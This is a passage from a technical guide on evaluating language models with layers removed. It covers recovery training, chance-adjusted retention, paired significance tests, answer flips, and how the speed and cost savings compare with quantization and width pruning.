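After alignment training, a model with half its layers removed had 85% of the original's GSM8K score, up from 35% before, but only 59% of its HumanEval score. The comparison isn't clean, since the intact model went through its own developer's alignment and NVIDIA took some of that model's scores from earlier publications. Even so, the recovery shows that removing layers doesn't necessarily destroy mathematical ability beyond repair. It is unclear whether the model regained its arithmetic or learned to write solutions that need less of it, because Shrestha and colleagues ran the first-digit test on the version without alignment training.

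Sreenivas and colleagues may also have used weaker distillation than they could have. They trained the depth-pruned Llama to match only the teacher's output probabilities, whereas *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA paper, recommends also matching the teacher's internal states when a model loses much of its depth.

### Loops that disappear while the errors stay

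The long-reasoning study described earlier shows most clearly how recovery can hide damage. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their pruned reasoning models on 1,000 or 10,000 problems with long worked solutions, training either all the weights or a small set of added ones. Training all the weights on 10,000 problems worked best. It helped Qwen3-8B most when two or three layers were missing, but accuracy stayed far below the original model's, and the gap widened as the thinking budget grew. With one layer missing, the gains were small and inconsistent.

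Repeated text, by contrast, almost vanished after fine-tuning. At most 3% of the pruned models' answers contained loops, compared with 30% for the intact s1.1-7B and 10% for the intact Qwen3-8B. A low loop count is therefore no longer evidence that a model works well once it has had recovery training.

On the AIME problem where s1.1-7B got stuck in a loop after losing one layer, fine-tuning replaced the loop with a wrong answer. The problem involves the smallest prime p for which p² divides some n⁴ + 1. Before fine-tuning, the pruned model had found the right prime, 17. Afterwards, it wrote a search through the small primes that looked more competent, but it stopped at 11 and gave n = 5 as its final answer. But 5⁴ + 1 is 626, which isn't divisible by 11, let alone 121.

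After fine-tuning, the pruned models also recovered the habit of checking their work without recovering the accuracy that checking should bring. Wang and colleagues emphasise that in most cases fine-tuning did not restore self-correction behaviours to their original frequency. Averaged over the six pruned versions of s1.1-7B, though, the fine-tuned models checked their work 2.18 times per answer, against 2.17 for the intact model, and backtracked slightly more often. Only subgoal setting stayed lower, at 3.6 against 5.0. These figures count phrases such as "let me verify", so they don't measure whether the checks were any good.

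Recovery also depended on the learning rate. When the researchers removed one deep layer from Qwen3-8B and trained added weights, the model scored 60% on AIME at one learning rate and 23% at a rate ten times higher. They picked the best rate for each test using scores on that same test, which favours recovery, but the gain from longer thinking still did not return. They don't rule out that retraining on a much larger scale could restore it.

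### Choosing recovery data by the damage

If pruning harms abilities unevenly, recovery data can concentrate on the worst losses. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *PASER*, turn this idea into a method for pruned models in general. They group the instructions of a recovery dataset by meaning, on the assumption that similar instructions draw on the same capability. For each group they run the intact and the pruned model on the reference answers and compare the two models' probabilities at every token. The average difference, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the group's damage score. It is zero if the models agree exactly. Each group then receives a share of the training budget in proportion to its score:

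examples for group k = total budget × damage score of group k / sum of all damage scores

With a budget of 10,000 examples and scores of 0.30 for mathematics, 0.15 for code and 0.05 for general questions, the groups would get 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples. Within each group, the method prioritizes examples with a large divergence and a short text, and filters out those whose content conflicts with examples already chosen. He, Yin and colleagues report better recovery than with randomly chosen data or standard selection methods, using 4% to 20% of the original dataset.

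The damage score also gives an evaluator an early indication of where a pruned model has changed. However, both models receive the correct text up to each token in the comparison, so the score misses the errors that build up in long answers when a model continues from its own mistakes. A high score also shows only that the probabilities changed, which can happen when a model merely changes its wording.

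Targeted data also makes it harder to choose tests. If mathematics gets 60% of the budget, a mathematics benchmark will probably show a strong recovery, so the evaluator also needs to test the abilities that got little or nothing. The same problem arises when pruning is part of adapting a model to one task, as in *GradPruner* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2026), which removes layers while fine-tuning the model on data for that task. The user wants a good score on the task, but that score is not evidence about the model's other abilities.

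### A procedure for testing recovery

1. **Fix the budget first.** Decide on the data, the number of training steps and the learning rate before looking at any test score, and use a separate validation set for any tuning. If the budget can grow, run it at two sizes, such as 10,000 and 100,000 examples. A score that is still rising at the larger size is a lower bound on what recovery can achieve.
2. **Score the model before and after.** Run every test on the pruned model straight after the deletion, and again after recovery training. Give the intact model the same training, as in the section on fair comparisons, and report the share recovered for each test. If the score before training is close to zero, add an easier test, such as first-digit arithmetic, that can still register partial damage.
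3. **Test at three distances from the recovery data.** For a model that has trained on school mathematics, the nearest test is GSM8K problems it hasn't seen. A test of the same skill in another form comes next, such as single sums or MATH500. The furthest is a skill the data didn't cover, such as closing brackets, recalling rare facts or summarising an article. Remove any test question that also appears in the training data.
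4. **Read a sample of answers from both stages.** Count loops, wrong calculations and wrong approaches separately, so that a model that has traded loops for confident errors doesn't pass as repaired.
5. **State the budget next to every recovered score.** "After fine-tuning" can describe very different amounts of work:

| Study | Recovery training |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions |
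| Lu and colleagues | Two passes over Alpaca, about 2.2 hours on two GPUs |
| Shrestha and colleagues, main experiments | About 90,000 answers from the intact model, on one GPU |
| Sreenivas and colleagues | 94 billion tokens on 32 multi-GPU servers, after about 100 billion to adapt the teacher, with alignment training afterwards |

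## Turning scores into comparable losses

The instruction-following model that Ding and colleagues tested lost 8 percentage points on classification and 16 on PopQA, a test of recall, after ShortGPT removed 20% of its layers. These drops aren't directly comparable, because the tests have different starting scores and different scores for guessing. The classification average started at 74%, and guessing would earn about 36%. PopQA started at 29%, and guessing earns almost nothing.

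### Retention and the chance level

Ding and colleagues measure damage by retention:

retention = pruned score / original score

This counts the points that guessing would earn as ability that survived. Chance-adjusted retention removes them from both scores:

chance-adjusted retention = (pruned score − chance level) / (original score − chance level)

If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/m. With c = 1/m as the chance level, k = (score − c)/(1 − c). Chance-adjusted retention is the pruned model's k divided by the original's, so it estimates how much of the original model's ability to answer the questions remains after pruning. The estimate is rough because a model that can rule out two of four options scores above chance without being able to identify the answer.

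The table applies both formulas to the model after ShortGPT removed 60% of its layers.

| Test | Chance level | Original | Pruned | Retention | Chance-adjusted retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50 | 82.3 | 60.3 | 73% | 32% |
| PIQA | 50 | 80.8 | 57.2 | 71% | 23% |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 77.7 | 52.4 | 67% | 9% |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 46.8 | 26.6 | 57% | 7% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 83.0 | 35.6 | 43% | 18% |
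| ARC-Easy | 25 | 87.2 | 35.6 | 41% | 17% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 61.4 | 23.1 | 38% | −5% |
| Average | 35.7 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 56% | 15% |

The model keeps about 15% of its above-chance score, although its raw retention is more than half. Raw retention is also highest on the three two-option tests, so it mostly ranks the tests by their number of options. With 20% of the layers removed, average raw retention is 89% and average chance-adjusted retention is 80%.

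Always answering yes scores about 62% on BoolQ, so 62% is a better floor than 50%. With the higher floor, BoolQ's chance-adjusted retention with 60% of layers removed drops from 32% to −9%, and the average drops from 15% to 11%. With 20% removed, the average barely changes (80% to 79%), but BoolQ drops from 57% to 31%. The higher floor is the safer choice whenever a damaged model might favour one answer.

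The correction can also remove an apparent difference between abilities. With 20% of its layers removed, the model kept 79% of its HumanEval+ score and 89% of its classification score, but the correction lowers the classification figure to 80%. The comparison still favours code, because Ding and colleagues count a programming problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes.

Chance-adjusted retention becomes unstable when the original model scores close to chance. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The original model scored only 21.8 points above chance, so that error amounts to about 10 points of chance-adjusted retention. If the original score is within a few standard errors of chance, the evaluator should report the scores without the ratio.

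### Whether the loss exceeds the noise

On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the reasoning model's score fell from 20% to 3.3% under ShortGPT, or from 6 correct answers to 1. If the 7 correct answers had landed at random in two sets of 30, a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.10. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, so the fall is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The perplexity criterion left the model with no correct answers, and that difference of one answer lowers the p-value to 0.02. On MATH500, the fall from 71.8% to 52.0% is a drop from 359 correct answers to 260, which is more than six standard errors.

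Fisher's test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the models question by question. It counts b, the questions that only the original model gets right, and c, the questions that only the compressed model gets right, and ignores the rest. If compression did no harm on average, each counted question would be equally likely to fall in either group. The p-value is then the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

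On AIME, the result depends on which problem the pruned model solved. If the original model had solved it too, b is 5 and c is 0, and the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. If not, b is 6 and c is 1, and it is 8/128, or 0.06. (These values count only losses. Fisher's test gives 0.05 on the same basis.) Published totals don't reveal which case applies, so evaluators should publish the result for every question. The standard error of the difference in accuracy on N questions also comes from b and c:

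standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions, then repeated the evaluation with changes that should have had no effect, such as different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers still switched between right and wrong, because rounding errors depend on the order of calculations. The paired test flagged none of these runs, but it did flag a version that stored information about earlier tokens at lower precision, even though its accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points. In that version, about 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right.

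Their analysis also shows how many questions a test needs. To detect a true loss δ four times out of five at the 5% level, when a share f of the answers changes, an evaluator needs roughly

N = 6.2 · f / δ²

If 10% of answers change, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 1,550 questions, and detecting a 5-point loss takes about 250. On AIME's 30 problems, with 20% of answers changing, a single run can reliably detect only losses of about 20 points or more. A 20-point loss would mean that Ding and colleagues' model failed every problem it could previously solve.

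These formulas assume that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that correcting for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The same correction applies to a factual test that asks ten questions about each fact.

### Several runs of the same model

A reasoning model that samples its tokens can give different answers on each run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, including s1.1-7B, which Wang and colleagues later pruned. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs and advise averaging at least ten runs. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30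 problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points.

Averaging reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered each AIME 2024 problem eight times, and its average score was 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% with three different seeds. Repeated runs also can't make up for having only 30 problems. If the problems range evenly from impossible to certain, Miller calculates, K answers per problem multiply the variance of the score by

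(1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling ten answers per problem cuts the variance to 40% of its original value, and no number of answers can cut it below a third. The remaining uncertainty is about how well the model would do on other problems of the same kind, and only adding problems reduces it.

A non-significant loss on a small test also doesn't show that an ability survived. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) chose the smallest difference that would matter before the experiment, 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, and treated a faster version of a model as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval fell within that margin. He also compared two samples from the unchanged model, for which the true difference is zero, and measured a difference of −0.05. Evaluators of pruned models can run the same check and call an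 ability preserved only if, for example, the interval excludes a loss of more than 3 points.

### The best of 32 deletions

Single-layer experiments measure dozens of deletions, and noise exaggerates the best and worst results, which readers are likely to focus on. Suppose that deleting any one of 32 layers lowers accuracy by exactly 2 points, and that each measurement uses 200 questions on which 10% of the answers change. The standard error is then 2.2 points. The highest of 32 independent measurements is typically about two standard errors above the average, so the best deletion would appear to raise accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The small gains that Song and colleagues saw after some deletions may be noise of this kind. For the same reason, the deletion that appears most harmful looks worse than it is.

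The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half. Evaluators who test every deletion for significance should also correct for the number of tests. If none of the 32 deletions had any effect, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level is about 80%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison the evaluator ran, including those left out of the report. To check a ranking of layers, Garcia recommends doubling the number of prompts, recalculating, and distrusting the order if it changes much.

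### Answers that change in both directions

The counts b and c are also informative when they are equal and accuracy stays the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call every change between right and wrong a flip. They deleted increasing numbers of the last layers of Llama-2-13B and tested it on MMLU. Accuracy hardly changed, while the share of flipped answers rose almost linearly. Part of the flat MMLU curve that Gromov and colleagues reported may therefore hide steady change in individual answers.

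Damage can correct as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's preferred option and the next best. Margins are smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In their test, storing Llama-2-70B's weights in 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. For a model that starts at 60% accuracy, those rates would spoil right answers on 3.0% of all questions and change wrong answers on 5.3%. If a third of the changed wrong answers landed on the right option, the model would regain 1.8 points of accuracy. In practice more than a third do, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

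A high flip rate alone doesn't prove harm. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed 8.7% of its answers without losing accuracy. An evaluation should therefore report b and c separately, along with the flip rate between two runs of the intact model.

In written text, the equivalent of a flip is a change in the most probable next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted these changes in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, some with layers removed. The rate of change nearly equalled the total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. Kullback-Leibler divergence, the more common measure, was less reliable across models and texts. In 11% of comparisons between compressed models,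 it was lower for the model that had changed more decisions, against 1% for total variation. Token flips and total variation are therefore better than Kullback-Leibler divergence for comparing how much pruning changed a model's predictions on mathematics and on prose. Neither measures quality, because a changed comma counts as much as a changed digit.

### Tests of unequal difficulty

Small margins also explain why harder tests usually lose more, whatever ability they measure. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), earlier work found that storing weights in 4 bits did the most harm on questions the full model was already unsure about. In Dutta and colleagues' 4-bit experiments, 3% to 6% of answers flipped on PIQA, which is easy for these models, and 8% to 16% flipped on MMLU.

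Pruning can look selective even when it damages all capabilities equally. Suppose that it lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 on every question. A test score of 95% would fall to 87%, and a score of 60% would fall to 36%. The model would retain 92% of its original score on the first test and 59% on the second.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, varied difficulty while keeping the task the same. They deleted the smallest weights of Vicuna-7B and tested it on MMLU with two, three or four options per question, and with between zero and five worked examples in the prompt. They also tested it on trivia questions with longer or shorter passages around the answer. In each case, accuracy fell more on the harder version. Deleting 14% of the weights lowered accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples, but not when it had five.

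The reported effect of the number of answer options may come partly from the loss measure, which ignores the chance level. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses randomly on the rest scores 80% with two options and 70% with four. If pruning halves the share it can answer, it scores 65% and 47.5%. It retains 81% of its original score with two options and 68% with four, but 50% in both cases if chance is subtracted from the scores first.

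An evaluator should therefore compare abilities on questions that were equally hard for the intact model:

1. Run the intact model ten times on each test and record how often it solves each question, after subtracting the chance level on multiple-choice tests.
2. Sort the questions into bands by success rate, and draw the same number from each band of each test.
3. Run the intact model again to get the baseline score. The intact model solved some questions by luck in the first runs, so its score will fall a little without any pruning, and the old runs would count that as damage.

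If mathematics still loses more than recall on questions matched for difficulty, difficulty doesn't adequately explain the gap. Harder questions don't always lose more anyway. In Wu and colleagues' tests, common facts usually lost a larger share of their accuracy than rare ones.

### Double dissociation

Two interventions with opposite effects give stronger evidence that two abilities are separate. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. In the standard example, as described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to one brain area (Broca's) impairs speaking, while damage to another (Wernicke's) impairs understanding speech.

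Suppose deleting one layer from a language model reduces its performance by 40% on mathematics and 10% on recall. Mathematics may simply be more fragile than recall. But if deleting a different layer reduces performance by 10% on mathematics and 40% on recall, that difference in fragility can't explain both results.

When one intervention harms mathematics more than recall and another harms recall more than mathematics, the two abilities may still depend on the same layers. For example, if mathematics declines steadily while recall holds and then collapses, light pruning will harm mathematics more and heavy pruning will harm recall more. The evaluator should therefore also check that the first intervention harms mathematics more than the second does, and that the second harms recall more than the first does. If both abilities depended on one shared resource, whichever intervention damaged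 that resource more would do more harm to both, so one of these checks would fail.

No study of layer removal described so far meets this standard. Nepal and colleagues found layers whose removal hurt mathematics far more than trivia, but no layer with the opposite effect. The results of weight pruning and layer pruning studies together come closer. Jin and colleagues found that deleting weights harmed recall before it harmed the use of information in the prompt, while Gromov and colleagues found that deleting layers harmed mathematics before exam knowledge. But these studies used different models and different pairs of abilities, and deleting layers also harms recall when a model has to write the facts itself, so together they only suggest a dissociation. Demonstrating one would require deleting layers from one copy of a model and weights from another, in several amounts, and giving both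 copies the same two matched tests.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models' average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in all four domains. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activity with values from a different version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The pattern held in both directions, so disrupting the neurons for either of two domains hurt that domain more than the other.

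The neurons for the four domains were mostly different, but they were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Deleting one of those layers would therefore remove neurons for several abilities at once, which helps explain why deleting layers rarely impairs one ability and leaves the others intact.

A double dissociation shows that a single scale of damage can't describe both abilities, which is enough to justify reporting them separately. It doesn't prove that the model has separate modules, because, according to *Systemic neuropsychology*, networks whose functions are spread across many parts can also produce a double dissociation.

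### Averages that hide the worst loss

Averaging the scores on PopQA and the seven classification tests gives 68.6% for the original model and 59.7% with 20% of the layers removed. The smaller model therefore retains 87% of the original average, compared with 89% when PopQA is excluded. PopQA lost more than half of its score, but including it lowers retention by only 2 percentage points, and adding more multiple-choice tests would dilute its effect further.

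A better report plots retention against pruning ratio, with one curve per family. The table gives these values for ShortGPT, using chance-adjusted retention for classification and plain retention for the written tests, where guessing adds little to the score. The mathematics row comes from the reasoning model and the other rows from the instruction-following model, so comparisons between mathematics and the other families are only approximate.

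| Family | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (seven tests) | 80% | 53% | 15% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82% | 43% | 15% |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 79% | 15% | 0% |
| Recall (PopQA) | 45% | 32% | 19% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 72% | 5% | 0% |

With 20% of the layers removed, recall is the worst family by a wide margin. With 40% removed, mathematics and code have collapsed, while recall has dropped only slightly further. No single ranking of abilities from fragile to robust fits all three columns. At each ratio, the headline figure should be the worst family's retention with its confidence interval, followed by the average.

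Kaplan's results show why the task family with the largest loss matters to users. A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that stopped computing at layer 15 for some tokens lost 0.7 points on English prose and 2.5 on multi-step mathematics. It solved 6 of 27 mathematics problems, while the full model solved 19.

The worst of many results is also partly bad luck, like the most harmful of 32 deletions. Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test allows for this. For each benchmark it computes

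z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and takes the largest value. It then replaces every changed answer with a coin toss, repeats this many times, and counts how often the largest simulated value is at least as large as the real one. A pooled test, which adds up b and c over all benchmarks, is better at detecting a small loss spread over everything, but AIME's 30 problems would disappear among the thousands in other tests. The max drop result also depends on how the evaluator groups the questions, so the families have to be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

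## Weighing the loss against the savings

A pruned model is worth using only if the time and memory it saves outweigh the accuracy it loses. Both the savings and the loss need to be measured, because the pruning ratio is only a rough guide to them.

### What a shorter model saves

Every layer does the same amount of computing per token, so deleting a quarter of the layers removes close to a quarter of the floating-point operations (FLOPs). The model also needs less memory for its weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 8.0 billion parameters, and removing half its layers leaves 4.5 billion (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Small LLMs*). That is 56% of the original because the embedding and output parameters remain.

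The attention cache shrinks too. It holds the vectors that each attention module has computed for earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't recompute them for every new one. Each layer stores an equal share, so the cache shrinks in proportion to the number of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B it takes about 128 kilobytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore fills about 16 gigabytes, as much as the weights, and so do 16 users with 8,000 tokens each. Removing 8 of the 32 layers would free about 4 gigabytes of that. Kim and colleagues found that the memory savings grow with the number of requests a GPU handles at once. Their pruned 13-billion-parameter models could write 512 tokens for each of 64 simultaneous requests, while the original ran out of memory.

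Users notice the time to first token, which is mostly spent processing the prompt, and the time for each token after that. Latency usually means the time for a whole request. Service operators care more about throughput, the number of tokens per second across all requests.

### Why the pruning ratio is a poor guide to speed

Two models with the same share of parameters removed can run at very different speeds. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) set half of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to zero. Throughput rose by only 2% when the zeros could fall anywhere, because the GPU still processed them. Throughput rose by 72% to 75% when two of every four neighbouring weights were zero, a pattern that some GPUs can exploit.

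They also tested NVIDIA's two public half-size models, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers. The two need almost the same computation, 1.03 and 1.05 trillion FLOPs, but the model with fewer layers had 1.89 times the original throughput and the narrower one 1.65 times. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller speed gap for LLaVA, a model that reads images and text. At 30% compression, FLOPs differed by less than 0.5%, but latency was 80.7 milliseconds with layers removed and 84.4 with layers narrowed.

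The GPU spends a fixed amount of time launching each layer's work, and narrowing the layer doesn't reduce it. *The Framework Tax* (2023) measured this overhead in BERT, an older family of language models. Adding layers always raised latency, but widening them didn't when the GPU handled few requests at once. Kim and colleagues add that width pruning often leaves matrices with dimensions that GPUs handle inefficiently, for example because they aren't divisible by 8.

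For layer removal alone, the ratio predicts speed fairly well. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026), removing 37.5% of the layers made inference 1.56 times as fast, close to the 1.6 times that strict proportion would give. An evaluator should still measure speed with the hardware, prompt lengths and number of simultaneous requests expected in real use.

### Speed and accuracy after mild pruning

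Shrestha and colleagues measured decoding throughput on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, with a context of 512 tokens. The table lists throughput alongside the share of the original score that each model kept after Block Influence pruning and recovery training on the intact model's answers. The paper reports throughput for "about 10%, 18% and 25%" of layers removed, and the exact layer counts follow from its memory figures.

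| Model and layers removed | Throughput | Weights (GB) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 3 of 32 | 1.13× | 13.7 | 93% | 76% | 56% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6 of 32 | 1.23× | 12.5 | 82% | 66% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 of 32 | 1.30× | 11.7 | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 3 of 28 | 1.08× | 12.9 | 88% | 69% | 71% | 91% |
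| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 5 of 28 | 1.16× | 12.0 | 54% | 41% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 7 of 28 | 1.31× | 11.2 | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |

The intact models take 15.0 and 14.2 gigabytes. The fourth row may contain an error, because the paper reports identical scores for Qwen with two and with three layers removed.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that removing two layers keeps 85% to 90% of performance and raises throughput by 10% to 15%. The throughput estimate is too high. Two layers are 6% of Llama's depth and 7% of Qwen's, so removing them would raise throughput by 7% or 8% if running time is proportional to depth. The measured gains of 8% and 13% came from removing three layers. Retention also depends on which layers are removed. With two layers removed, Llama's average over the four tests was 86% of the original under Block Influence but 57% when the deepest layers went first,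 because its XSum score fell to 4% of the original. Qwen kept 80% under Block Influence and 90% when the deepest layers went first.

### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in one number:

cost per correct answer = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability R, a correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average, so its expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by R. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost, however cheap its tokens are. Among the early 2025 models tested, the one with the cheapest tokens was often not the cheapest to use. For example, the expected cost of solving a MATH500 problem was $3.38 with Llama-3.1-8B and $0.21 with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Both figures allow for paying a human expert when that is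 cheaper.

For a pruned model, only the cost relative to the original matters. If both models write answers of the same length, it is

relative cost = relative cost per token / retention

Take the best GSM8K scores of the Llama and Qwen models that Shrestha and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, with 25% of the layers removed. Suppose that a token then costs 0.75 of what it did before. Multiplying that by the intact model's score and dividing by the pruned model's gives the relative cost:

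Llama: 0.75 × 79.3 / 51.5 = 1.15

Qwen: 0.75 × 89.4 / 65.2 = 1.03

The pruned Llama takes about 15% more compute time per correct answer than the original model, and the pruned Qwen takes about 3% more. Using the measured throughput instead of the ideal 0.75 raises these increases to 19% and 5%.

Smaller deletions come out a little better on some tests. These are the relative costs for Llama, from the measured throughput and retention in the earlier table:

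| Layers removed | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.98 |

Removing three layers reduces the compute needed per correct GSM8K answer by 4% but increases the compute needed per correct MBPP+ program by 59%. None of these deletions reduces the compute per correct answer by more than 4% on any of the three tests.

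This measure flatters pruned models in one respect, because it assumes that someone can recognise a wrong answer for free and try again. Retrying also fails if the model gets some problems wrong every time. A user who pays for every mistake should use the total cost of a question instead:

total cost = cost of one attempt + (1 − accuracy) × cost of dealing with a wrong answer

The pruned Llama saves 0.25 of an attempt per question but gives 27.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so it saves money overall only if a wrong answer costs less than 0.25 / 0.278 = 0.9 of an attempt. Even on classification, the best of the models that Ding and colleagues pruned by 20% lost 5.2 points on average. It saves money only if a wrong label costs less than about four attempts, and having a person check and correct the label costs far more than that.

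### When answers get longer

If the pruned model writes longer or shorter answers than the original, length enters as another factor:

relative cost = relative cost per token × relative length / retention

If removing a quarter of the layers makes answers a third longer, it saves nothing, even if accuracy is unchanged. Removing one of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers saves less than 3% per token, so answers that are 3% longer cancel the saving.

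Loops lengthen answers by much more than that. Suppose that a normal answer takes 2,000 tokens and a looping one runs to a limit of 8,192. Wang and colleagues found that removing one layer from Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT raised the share of looping answers from 10% to 40%. The average answer would then grow from about 2,600 to 4,500 tokens, and the compute per answer would rise by 66%, before counting any loss of accuracy. With two layers removed, every answer looped, so the compute would nearly triple. Fine-tuning removed the loops but not the wrong answers, so it corrects the length in the formula but leaves retention low.

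Reasoning models are the most at risk from pruning because generating text takes almost all of their compute, and pruning can make that text longer and less often correct. Users may also see nothing until the hidden reasoning ends, so longer reasoning delays the first visible token.

The clearest measurements of how longer reasoning can offset faster generation come from quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found that 4-bit weights made Qwen3-4B generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on short outputs. But the quantized model took 292 seconds to answer a set of multi-step reasoning questions, compared with 285 for the original, because it wrote longer chains of thought. In a separate test with 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B, 10% longer reasoning raised the wait for the slowest tenth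 of users from at least 1,050 seconds to at least 1,400. The researchers recommend reporting the relative change in reasoning length alongside accuracy, and evaluators of pruned models can compute this change the same way.

Some of the extra length may be avoidable. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that quantized models often reach the right intermediate answer but don't commit to it. Lowering the probability of 50 words that signal hesitation shortened their reasoning by 12% to 23%. General repetition penalties did not fix pruned models in Wang and colleagues' tests, but this narrower penalty is easy to try.

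### Other ways to buy the same speed

The obvious alternative to removing layers is to make them narrower. The table gives the average loss in Ding and colleagues' experiments, as a share of the original score, for four methods that remove layers and two that narrow them.

| Parameters removed | Tasks | Layers removed | Width reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Classification | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| 20% | Generation | 22.9% | 22.3% |
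| 20% | Reasoning | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| 40% | Classification | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| 40% | Generation | 55.6% | 41.8% |
| 40% | Reasoning | 85.4% | 77.7% |

At 20% pruning, layer removal does as well as width pruning or better, and it is faster at an equal parameter count. At 40%, width pruning keeps 58% of the generation score, about a third more than the 44% that layer removal keeps. That would outweigh a speed advantage like the 15% that von Rad and colleagues measured between NVIDIA's two models. For reasoning at 40%, both methods lose more than three quarters of the score, so neither is a sensible choice.

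Skipping layers token by token is another option. The ratio for these methods is the share of computation that the average token skips. SkipGPT, the best method of this kind for the instruction-following model, lost 2.8% on both classification and generation at a 40% ratio. On the reasoning model, it lost 92% at a 20% ratio and scored zero on four of the five tests. MOD, which fixes how many tokens each layer processes, kept 40% of the reasoning score, still less than layer removal did. All the weights stay in memory with these methods. Deciding which layers to skip also takes time, so speed has to be measured here too.

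Quantization is the strongest alternative to removing layers. The table combines von Rad and colleagues' measurements of throughput and accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column applies the formula for relative cost to GSM8K, assuming answers of equal length.

| Version | Throughput | Weights on disk (GB) | GSM8K | MATH500 | Cost per correct GSM8K answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00× | 15.0 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 1.00 |
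| 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | 1.33× | 8.5 | 73.1 | 24.0 | 0.79 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 1.00× | 5.4 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 1.07 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 0.92× | 5.4 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 1.14 |
| Half the layers removed | 1.89× | 8.5 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 1.35 |
| Width reduced to the same size | 1.65× | 8.5 | 51.6 | 12.4 | 0.90 |

The 8-bit model gained about as much throughput as Shrestha and colleagues' Llama did from losing a quarter of its layers (1.33 times against 1.30), but it kept 95% of its GSM8K score while the Llama kept 76%. The two teams measured speed under different conditions, so the throughput comparison is approximate, but the 19-point difference in retention is too large for that to explain. The 4-bit versions cut latency by 24% to 31% without raising throughput, so they suit a single user better than a busy server. Quantization took 10 to 17 minutes, while recovery training for the model with half its layers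 took an estimated 140 hours on a large cluster.

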